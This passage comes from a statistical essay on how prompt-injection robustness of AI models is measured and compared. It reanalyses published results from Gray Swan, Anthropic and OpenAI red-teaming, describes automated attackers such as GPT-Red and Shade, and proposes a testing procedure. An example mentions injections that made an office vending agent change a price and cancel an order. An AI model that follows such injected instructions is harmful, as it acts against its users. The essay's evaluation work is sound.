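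The same bias can also hide an improvement. Attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Only the reasoning version was in the competition, and 211 of the attacks came from there, so the measured benefit of reasoning might have been larger without them. Like Cisco's result for Grok, this comparison covers a single model.

Luck affects the selection too, because an attack needed to work only once to qualify. If Opus 4.5 had been retested under a new name, some of the 44 attacks that once broke it would have failed, and readers might have concluded that Anthropic had fixed those weaknesses. The team acknowledges that running each attack once can be unreliable and suggests repeating the runs and resampling the results.

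### What 28 scenarios can show

By July 2026, the benchmark Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5 contained 1,130 deduplicated attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced most of the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* added the result for Claude Fable 5. Each result is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. If each rate is an average over the 28 scenarios, multiplying it by 28 gives the expected number of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds.

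| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 1.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 5.8 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by about a sixth of one scenario. Replacing a single scenario could reverse their order, so the benchmark doesn't show which of them is more resistant in general. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ by about one scenario.

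The strength of the evidence from the larger gaps depends on how successful attacks are spread across scenarios. In the worst case, attacks on a given scenario either always or never succeed within 15 attempts, so the benchmark provides only 28 independent results per model. The Wilson interval would then be about 0% to 15% for Opus 5 and 9% to 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A paired test is more suitable because both models faced the same scenarios. If attacks succeeded against Sol but not Opus 5 in six scenarios, and the reverse never happened, the exact p-value would be 0.03. With five such scenarios, it would be 0.06.

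The evidence would be stronger if Sol's successes were spread thinly across many scenarios. The 18-point gap probably extends to other scenarios of the same kind, but readers would need results for each scenario to be confident of that. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, reliably distinguishing 2.0% from 5.5% would take about 460 scenarios per model in the worst case, or fewer with a paired test.

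The 1,130 attacks are also too few to reliably distinguish models with similar results. The single-attempt success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If the testers ran each attack once and counted all attacks equally, those rates correspond to two and six successes. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time.

### Where the successes fall

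If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 3.0%

The reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. As in CAISI's repeated test, the likely explanation is that the chance of success differs between scenarios or between attacks.

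The two figures would fit a model that is vulnerable in only one scenario. If attacks in that scenario worked 5.3% of the time and attacks in the other 27 never worked, the average success rate for one attempt would be 0.19%. At least one of 15 attempts in the vulnerable scenario would succeed 56% of the time, which averages to 2.0% across all 28 scenarios. Two vulnerable scenarios, each with a 2.2% success rate per attempt, would also fit. If the 15 attempts instead repeated a single attack, the same calculation would put all the successes among roughly 40 of the 1,130 attacks.

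If Ana's assistant did the kind of work in the one weak scenario, the 2.0% average would greatly understate her risk.

An older Gray Swan benchmark shows the same pattern much more clearly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The model therefore resisted all 100 attempts in more than a third of cases, while the rest were much easier to attack than the 4.7% average suggests. These rates can't be compared with Opus 5's because the benchmark was different.

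### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public website that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including indirect prompt injection. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's.

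The choice of scenarios can't explain the 92-point gap between Argon and Nemotron, even if there were only 28 scenarios. Nemotron's weights are public, and a company that runs it can add its own filters, so the 94.3% figure describes the model alone, not every product built on it. The 0.2-point gap between Argon and Carbon is not evidence that the two differ. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 92,000 independent trials per model.

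Argon's 2.3% also should not be compared with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July. The changelog on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the prompt-injection benchmark, so the attacks or scenarios may have changed since July. As with AgentDojo, scores are comparable only within one version.

Changes to the competitions could also shift the scores. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, announced plans for quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the new contest offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the earlier one. Larger prizes may attract better attackers and raise success rates.

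### What Gray Swan publishes and who pays

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. Gray Swan released the competition's scenarios, code and judging system, so anyone can test a model with their own attacks. It kept most of the attacks private and offers to run the full benchmark on request. The public set contains 95 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models, so those closed models would do well on them.

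The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full data, and Dziemian says they can run the complete benchmark themselves, so they are in the best position to check Gray Swan's results. AI companies that took part received the attacks on their own models and on open models, and can use those attacks for training. Gray Swan holds back the attacks on other companies' closed models, but a company's training may still teach its model to resist some of them, because attacks built from the same simulation template worked on nine models.

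Each chart on the tracker has a measurement date, and Gray Swan allows anyone to reuse the data with attribution. It also publishes a changelog and a way to report errors. The home page gives each headline rate as a single percentage without an uncertainty interval. It identifies models by product name, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but a close comparison would also require the model snapshot and the settings, including any filters. Gray Swan had asked providers to switch off their filters for the competition.

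The UK institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition. Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, and one of Anthropic's models came first, but Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the paper. Gray Swan (2026) states that it now pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI companies and sells tools for testing and protecting agents. High attack success rates could help it sell protection, but the companies that hire it would presumably prefer low ones.

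Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, yet its Nemotron model had the worst prompt-injection result, so that result gives no sign that Gray Swan favoured a partner. A more direct conflict of interest could arise from "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", an entry bearing Gray Swan's name that the company added on 2 December. If the entry is a version that Gray Swan has hardened against attack, the company is scoring its own product on a private benchmark built from attacks it collected. A test by either government institute, using attacks that Gray Swan had not seen, would be better evidence of how well that version works.

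## Developers' own figures from unpublished tests

Developers usually disclose less about their own tests than Gray Swan does about its benchmark, so readers see little beyond the final rates. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers never hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on. The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of one kind of attack. The two figures can't be compared, and a different attacker could succeed more often than either rate.

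### What four developers report

Anthropic describes the browser test in the system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the injections. The attacker made ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 of the 129 scenarios had at least one success. No attempt succeeded when Anthropic switched on auto mode, which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions.

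Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always scans incoming content, so the 3.70% rate does not describe that product. The rate matters more to companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API, which provides the model without these safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a 0.05% attack success rate for direct injections, measured with GPT-Red, an internal model OpenAI trained to attack other models. For indirect injections, The Decoder put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at about 3.8%. That fits OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the newer model, meaning the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

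Google and Meta published less. VentureBeat found no injection rate in Google's documents for Gemini 3, only a claim of increased resistance, in a comparison that followed Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8. Google researchers also wrote a 2025 paper on defending Gemini against indirect injection. Meta's figure is for LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that developers can put around a model. On AgentDojo's public tasks, the filters cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat's comparison does not cover Meta's newer Muse models.

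| Test | Success rate | Unit counted | Attacker | Attempts | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | Attempts | Professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Off |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 0 of 129 | Scenarios | Professional red-teamers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | On |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | 0.05% | Attempts | GPT-Red | Not stated | Not stated |
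| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.77% | Attempts | GPT-Red | Not stated | Off |
| Gemini 3 | None found | – | – | – | – |
| LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo | 17.6%, then 1.75% | Not stated | Public benchmark | Not stated | Off, then on |

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks hidden in connected apps. That is an attack success rate of 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's in the browser. The two tests used different attacks on different kinds of task, so the matching rates don't show that the models are equally robust.

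Counting scenarios instead of attempts can also change how two models compare within one test. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold gap. But they succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios on Opus 5 and 9 of 129 on Sonnet 5, which is no evidence of a difference. The attempt rates differed more because attacks that worked on Opus 5 worked more often when repeated.

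### What the 0.05% rate covers

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI trained the attacker. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when its injection worked and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red can send a trial attack to its target, read what the target did and revise the wording. For indirect injections, it may change only one tool result or a small set of ordinary files.

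OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The 0.05% rate therefore measures resistance to an attacker that the model had trained against, although OpenAI held out the scenarios. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different rates:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
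| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in scenarios copied from Gray Swan's competition | 3.8% |
| Attacks, datasets and types of task held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| People's attacks from Gray Swan's competition | 0%, after a manual correction |

The held-out tests were deliberately hard. For one of them, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Scoring errors also kept every model below a perfect score on some tests. The highest rates therefore overstate the risk from a typical attack. For an assistant like Ana's, 3.8% is still more relevant than 0.05%, because her case is an indirect injection.

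Averaging over attempts can also make a persistent attacker look weak, because an attacker that breaks a scenario on its 50th try has succeeded in only 2% of its attempts. OpenAI averages the indirect rate over every query to the model, which suggests that the rate includes GPT-Red's trial attacks. However, OpenAI described GPT-Red's strength by the share of scenarios in which it broke GPT-5.1, which was 84%, compared with 13% for people.

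Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 0.05% rate. One success in 2,000 independent attempts would give an exact 95% interval from almost zero to 0.28%, while ten in 20,000 would give 0.02% to 0.09%. Publishing the number of attempts and scenarios would not help an attacker.

### No successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder reported that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. The standard calculation for a test with no successes supports a more modest conclusion. If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

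(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 129 scenarios the bound is 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43. The two-sided exact interval goes up to 2.8%.

The 2.3% bound applies to the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The average success rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, so 2.3% also bounds that rate. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%, but the results without safeguards show that they weren't. If each attempt had independently had the same 3.70% chance of success, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did.

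About 48 successes fell in only 11 scenarios, so the correlation between attempts at the same scenario must have been at least about 0.35. If the correlation was similar with safeguards on, the 1,290 attempts provide about as much information as 310 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is roughly 1%.

An attacker may also make many more than ten attempts. If an injection has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 87% in 200. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% equals 11 out of 14. If this test also had 14 scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 52% to 92%.

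The rule of three also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those the bound is meant to cover. Anthropic curated its 129, so the bound applies only to scenarios it would have chosen and attacked in the same way. In July, Anthropic listed the test among those in which attackers refine their attacks against the model. In September, when the test had 110 scenarios, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Fable 5.1 card that the attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and were then reused on newer ones. If the July attacks had the same origin, the result describes Opus 5's resistance to attacks developed for a different model.

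The zero for Opus 5 is probably better evidence about auto mode than about the model. Attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Repeating a test can also produce a success where there were none before. In May, according to VentureBeat, attackers had no successes in 129 environments against Opus 4.8 with thinking off and safeguards on. In July, Anthropic reported one success. Chance could easily explain that difference, as could a change in the safeguards.

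### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

Anthropic's coding tests show how little a low rate against one attacker may imply about another. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. For the September card it also built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic reported these success rates per attempt, with thinking on and no scanning for injections:

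| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 went from second place to last, and the stronger attacker broke it in all 40 scenarios. With scanning on, the attack success rate against it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. More attempts by the earlier attacker would have made the 2.68% figure more precise but wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers can't train on the exact scenarios they will face. Its result shows that the low rate isn't a general property of the model, but not that nine in ten real attacks would succeed.

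The rates for the two Fable models also partly measure Opus 4.8, because a filter passes possible hacking requests to it. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the 9.26% rate mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic disclosed the share of requests each model answered; without it, readers would have attributed the 9.26% to Fable 5.1.

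### Reasons to keep a test private

Published attacks can be used against deployed systems. GPT-Red's injections also worked on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where they changed a price and cancelled another customer's order. New safeguards for the machine were still in testing when OpenAI published the result. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. Old attacks can also stay dangerous, since attacks that Anthropic's testers developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on newer models without safeguards.

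Developers could also train on a published test, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. They rarely disclose their training data, so direct evidence of this is scarce, but a tester can write new items that match the public ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. When researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with school arithmetic problems, several families of models scored lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

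OpenAI's results suggest that something similar happens with injections. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell about 18-fold, while the success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell only from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of that difference comes from the different units, but even if the 15 attempts were independent, the Gray Swan figures would imply only a 3.5-fold drop per attempt. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red method, which is probably why it improved most against that kind of attack.

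A fixed public test set also becomes too easy as models improve. Anthropic says that Claude models have reached the top of most public injection benchmarks, so these no longer distinguish one release from the next. Private tests also need regular replacement, and outsiders have more trouble seeing what changed. OpenAI, for example, dropped two of its own injection evaluations because recent models had saturated them.

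### Reasons to publish it

Outsiders can't check the scoring without the kit. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from Gray Swan's competition on GPT-5.6, the judge recorded one success, which a person then reclassified as a failure. The correction may well be right, but it turned an imperfect result into a perfect one, and readers have to take it on trust. Rechecking only apparent successes can lower the measured success rate but never raise it, so testers should also recheck a sample of apparent failures.

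Errors in the settings are just as hard to see from outside. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled results in earlier cards. Runs of Claude 5 models marked "without thinking" had used thinking, because the API's default had changed. Someone with the code and logs could have found the mistake in July, when Opus 5 "without thinking" had an attack success rate of 0.39% in the computer-use test, with one of 14 scenarios broken. In September, with the right setting, the rate was 3.57%, with four broken. Anthropic had also started including answers from the fallback model, so the correction may not account for the whole increase.

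Private tests also make it hard to tell a better model from an easier test. In an earlier version of Anthropic's browser test, an attacker made 100 attempts per environment, and the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, about 2,200 to 3,200 per result. The July test had more environments, fewer attempts at each and different attacks. The drop from 1.4% to zero could reflect better safeguards, a less persistent attacker or both, and readers can't tell which.

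The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the attacks, which are only one part of a test kit. A developer could publish its scoring code, settings and number of successes in each scenario without giving attackers much help. Some scenarios might need to stay private so that models aren't trained on them, but results listed by scenario number would still let readers calculate clustered confidence intervals and see whether the successes fell in one scenario or many.

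### What partial disclosure lets readers check

Publishing a sample of attacks lets readers judge the scoring. Wallace and colleagues printed some of the attacks that OpenAI's attack models found. In one direct-injection test, the developer's instructions banned emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Few people would call that a hijacking, and readers could not have learned from the success rate alone that it was counted.

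The sample must be random to support the rate as well. Gray Swan's 95 public attacks are not a random sample, because Gray Swan chose ones that had failed on every closed model. A random sample would also help detect later training on the test, since a model trained on the public attacks should do better on them than on the private ones. By the earlier formula, each part would need about 200 independent attacks to reliably distinguish a 10% success rate on one from 20% on the other. OpenAI uses a related design in its jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacker it did not use in training.

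Giving outside testers the kit lets them check the scoring and settings without publishing the attacks. The British and American government institutes can do this with Gray Swan's benchmark. Outside testers can also make mistakes, and Gray Swan's thinking-settings error put wrong labels in more than one system card before the company found and reported it. Gray Swan runs Shade for Anthropic and tested Astra for OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect both developers' results. A second tester with access to the kit would reduce that risk.

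A developer can use a cryptographic hash to show that it has not altered its test kit. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that the contents are unchanged. Security researchers sometimes publish a hash of a newly found flaw so that they can later prove when they knew about it without revealing it early. A developer could publish a separate hash for each scenario, adding random text to each file so that nobody could work out a short scenario by guessing. When a test shrinks from 129 scenarios to 110, as Anthropic's did, readers could then see how many of the originals remained. They could not tell from the hashes whether the scenarios were realistic or the scoring correct, and they could verify the hashes only once someone gave them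 the files.

Releasing a test after a delay lets everyone check everything, including any hash. The obvious time to release it is when the developer retires it, as OpenAI retired its two saturated evaluations. By then the test has little value for comparing new models, so training on it does less harm. The developer should first check that the attacks no longer work on products still in use. A long delay limits what readers can reproduce, because the provider may have shut down the model snapshots that were tested.

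Rerunning old models on each new version of a test helps separate changes in the test from changes in the models. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and Anthropic began including fallback answers. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September with Opus 5's 2.0% in July would therefore understate the gap between the two models.

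Reruns are useful only if readers know which results are new. Sonnet 5's computer-use results with thinking on are identical in the July and September cards, at 2.25% without scanning and 1.46% with it. Each rate covers 2,800 attempts, and a rerun would be unlikely to match both exactly, so Anthropic probably copied the old results. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched. A card should give the snapshot and test date for every model in the table, including the old ones.

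## What the cases share, and a procedure for comparing models

Each of the eight cases supports a claim, but usually a narrower one than a reader would take from the headline figure. The table below uses one measurement from each case. Its second column counts the scenarios, goals or groups of attacks that a reader could reasonably treat as independent. This count is often far lower than the number of attempts.

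| Case | Independent scenarios | Attempts at each | Model version | Date | Test kit | Claim the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keylogger survey | 4 prompts, all for one program | 1 | Names and sizes of 36 models | Published October 2024 | No code or results for each model | Most of these small models would write a keylogger, some more readily than others |
| CAISI's repeated test | 5 attacker goals | 25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Published January 2025 | Framework public, strongest attacks private | Repeating an attack raised its success rate against this agent |
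| Turing re-analysis | 36 to 64 prompts per attack set, many of them rewordings | 25 | Named open models | First version October 2025 | Prompts public | The weighting of similar prompts can change which model looks safer |
| Snapshot test by Evertz and colleagues | 16 types of attack | About 62 | Ten dated snapshots | July 2025 | Code and data public | Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in vulnerability |
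| Jailbreak comparison re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues | 100 requests in the rerun | 392 for one method, 1 for the other | Llama 2 13B Chat | 2023 | Named request set, open model | Most of the winning method's advantage came from extra tries |
| Cisco's multi-turn test | About 97 groups of attacks per model | About 5 | Product names | Published 2026 | Scoring procedure not published | Two of fifteen models were far more vulnerable than the rest |
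| Gray Swan's benchmark | 28 | 15 | Product names | July 2026 | Most attacks private | Claude Opus 5 resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's browser test | 129 | 10 | Claude Opus 5, safeguards on | July 2026 | Private | Up to about 2.8% of similar scenarios could still fall to the same attackers |

The most common fault is running many attempts on few independent scenarios and then reporting an interval that is too narrow, or no interval at all. Publishing a total without the result for each scenario is nearly as common, and it prevents readers from pairing two models' results or seeing whether the successes were concentrated in one scenario. Two cases give product names without snapshots, and two score one model with attacks that testers developed against another. The other faults each appear in one case. The jailbreak comparison gave one method far more tries than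 its rival, and Gray Swan's competition, which supplied the attacks for its benchmark, let attackers choose their own targets.

### A procedure for comparing two models

These steps are for a tester who wants to know which of two models is more resistant to injection, and they would have prevented most of the faults. The tester has to complete the first two before seeing any results, because someone who has seen the results can choose whichever definition or threshold favours one model.

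1. State the estimand and the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues divide this into what counts as success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. The tester also has to say how attempts combine into a score. A precise definition can still be a bad one. The same team's example is a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

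2. Choose the smallest difference between the models that would change a decision, and calculate the number of scenarios from it. A company choosing an email assistant might not care about a gap of one percentage point but would care about five. Write down the threshold, the number of scenarios and the planned analysis, and save a dated copy.

3. Run both models on the same scenarios, in the same period and in interleaved order, alternating which model goes first. If model A runs on Monday and model B on Friday, a change in a provider's service during the week will look like a difference between the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score every model in the same way, but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. For adaptive attacks, that means equal effort by the attackers, not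 identical wording.

4. Request a dated snapshot, and log the version that the provider returns with each reply. Treat a reply from any other version as a failed call and repeat it.

5. Validate the judge separately on each model, by having people label a random sample of that model's replies.

6. Report intervals that respect the grouping of the scenarios, by attack idea, attacker's goal or user task.

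7. Release the logs. If the attacks have to stay private, release the number of successes and attempts for each numbered scenario.

8. Ask someone outside the team to rescore the saved logs and rerun part of the test. Even a small part is useful for finding mistakes. If a bug affects 20 of 200 scenarios, a random selection of 20 will include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

### Why the same scenarios help

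Suppose a tester runs models A and B once on each of 200 scenarios, and a model fails a scenario when the attack succeeds. A fails 30 scenarios and B fails 18, including 12 that both fail.

| | B failed | B resisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A resisted | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

A test that treats the results as two separate groups of 200 gives a p-value of about 0.065 for the difference between 15% and 9%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The exact McNemar test uses the pairing and sets aside the 176 scenarios on which the models had the same result, since those favour neither model. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the other 24 would be as likely to go against A as against B. A fair coin tossed 24 times would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6 about 2.3% of the time, so the p-value is 0.023.

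Both tests use the same data, but the unpaired test includes noise that pairing removes. If the two models failed independently, they would share about three failures (30 × 18/200 = 2.7). They shared 12, so some scenarios were evidently hard for both. A sample with many hard scenarios raises both models' failure rates, and most of that increase cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The unpaired test doesn't account for this cancellation because it treats the scenarios as if they had been drawn separately for each model.

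Pairing reduces the standard error of the 6-point gap from 3.2 points to 2.4, so the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points instead of from −0.3 to 12.3. Pairing does not have this benefit when the models fail on different scenarios. If they shared only three failures, the split would be 27 to 15 and the exact p-value would be about 0.09.

A paired design also needs fewer scenarios. If *D* is the share of scenarios on which the two models' results differ, and *d* is the gap between their rates, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about:

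*n* = 7.85 × (*D* − *d*²)/*d*²

Here *D* is 0.12 and *d* is 0.06, so the tester needs about 250 scenarios. The earlier formula for separate groups gives about 460 per model. The tester doesn't know *D* before the test and has to estimate it from a pilot or an older comparison.

The McNemar test still assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the attacker had the same goal in all 18 scenarios that only A failed, the result might reflect a single weakness in A. In that case, the tester should cluster the paired differences by goal.

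### A decision model tested on 510 cases

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, September 2026) followed much of this procedure. It tested one model under different attacks instead of comparing models, but the statistical problems are the same. The model was Jev, made by TypeSafe AI. Jev chooses one action from a list that the developer supplies, rather than writing text, and returns a probability for each action on the list.

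Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals and 17 user contexts from a public benchmark, InjecAgent, into 510 cases. An attack succeeded if Jev chose the attacker's action immediately after reading the injected text. They note that a successful attack would not necessarily have caused harm, since some actions need earlier steps to work. They inspected 100 examples by hand before finalizing the test. They required every call to come from version 1.13.0 and counted any mismatch as a failure. In the experiments that repeated calls, they interleaved the conditions. The main study took 54,060 calls.

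With that many calls, almost any effect can become statistically significant. One experiment tested whether a change in wording would make the attacks stronger. Before the analysis, Wu and Lim recorded the design with a hash and registered 0.02 as the smallest increase in the attacker's probability that they would treat as important. The stronger version of the wording raised the average probability by 0.003, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.005. The effect is probably real, but the whole interval lies below 0.02, so the effect is too small to matter by their standard.

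An average increase of 0.003 could come from just one or two of the 510 cases going from certain resistance to certain failure. Wu and Lim checked for this and found that the probability rose for 25 of the 30 goals, mostly by similarly small amounts. They also reported two registered predictions that turned out to be wrong, which readers might never have learned about if the team had chosen its hypotheses after seeing the results.

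Because the cases share goals and contexts, Wu and Lim used a two-way bootstrap, which resamples both. The computer draws 30 goals at random from the 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the 17 contexts. A case whose goal was drawn twice and whose context was drawn three times counts six times. The computer then recalculates the result, repeats this process 10,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two conditions, it keeps both results for each case together.

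In one experiment, the original attacks succeeded in nine of 510 cases (1.8%). The Wilson interval, which treats the cases as independent, runs from 0.9% to 3.3%. The two-way bootstrap interval is more than twice as wide, from 0% to 6.3%. All nine successes involved the same goal. The bootstrap draws 30 goals at random with replacement, so it omits that goal about 36% of the time ((29/30)³⁰), and the recalculated rate is then zero.

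The study also shows how pairing alone can mislead. Wu and Lim gave an automated attacker access to Jev's probabilities and 24 further tries at each case, which raised the number of successes from nine to 18. Nine cases went from resisted to hijacked and none went the other way, so an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.004. But five of the nine had the same goal as the original successes, and the other four shared a single user context, so they are closer to two pieces of evidence than nine. The final success rate was 3.5%, with a bootstrap interval of 0% to 10%. There is much stronger evidence for the smaller claim that the attacker's revisions raised the average probability of its chosen action. The increase was 0.035, with a bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.057.

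An attacker who keeps the best of 25 versions will sometimes keep one that did well by luck. Wu and Lim therefore tested each chosen version on five fresh calls and required at least three successes. One case passed with five successes after 16 revisions but had only two after 24. Requiring only one success would raise the number of passing cases from 18 to 22.

### Judging a replication

Wu and Lim ran the original attacks three times with five calls per case. The average increases in the attacker's probability were 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428, which is strong evidence that the measurement is repeatable on that version of Jev. The same team did all three runs on the same 510 cases, so they can't show whether the result would hold for other goals or other teams.

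Few replications will agree so closely, because most tests record only success or failure on far fewer trials. A changed score alone does not refute the earlier result. If two teams each run 100 independent trials on a model with a true success rate of 50%, their results will differ by 10 points or more about 18% of the time.

The proper way to compare a new rate with the original is to compute a 95% interval for the difference between them. With 100 trials in each test and rates near 50%, that interval extends about 14 points either way. Checking only whether the new rate falls inside the original 95% interval ignores the new rate's own sampling error. For two identical tests of the same size, the new rate will fall outside the original interval about 17% of the time, not 5%.

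An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the replication succeeded, because a very small replication would almost always produce one. The replicating team should decide beforehand on a margin, the largest gap it would still count as the same result. If the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin, the results agree. If the whole interval lies beyond it, they conflict. Otherwise the replication is inconclusive, and the team needs to run more scenarios. With a margin of 10 points, each test needs nearly 200 trials to establish agreement, even if the two rates turn out identical.

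When the original claim is that one model is more vulnerable than another, the replication should test whether the gap between them is similar to the original gap, because more skilled attackers could raise both rates and leave the gap unchanged. Requiring a second significant p-value is too strict. Even if the true rates and overlap matched those observed in the 200-scenario example, a rerun on 200 new scenarios would be significant at the 5% level only about six times in ten.

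What a real disagreement means depends on how the rerun was done. If it used the same kit and snapshot, the likely causes are a scoring error, a different setting or a change in the provider's service. If it used new attacks, both results may be right about different things. For example, InjecAgent reported that an added phrase strengthened its attacks on some language models, whereas Wu and Lim found that the phrase weakened them on Jev. Because Jev is a different kind of system, Wu and Lim's result limits how far the original finding extends but doesn't show that it was wrong.

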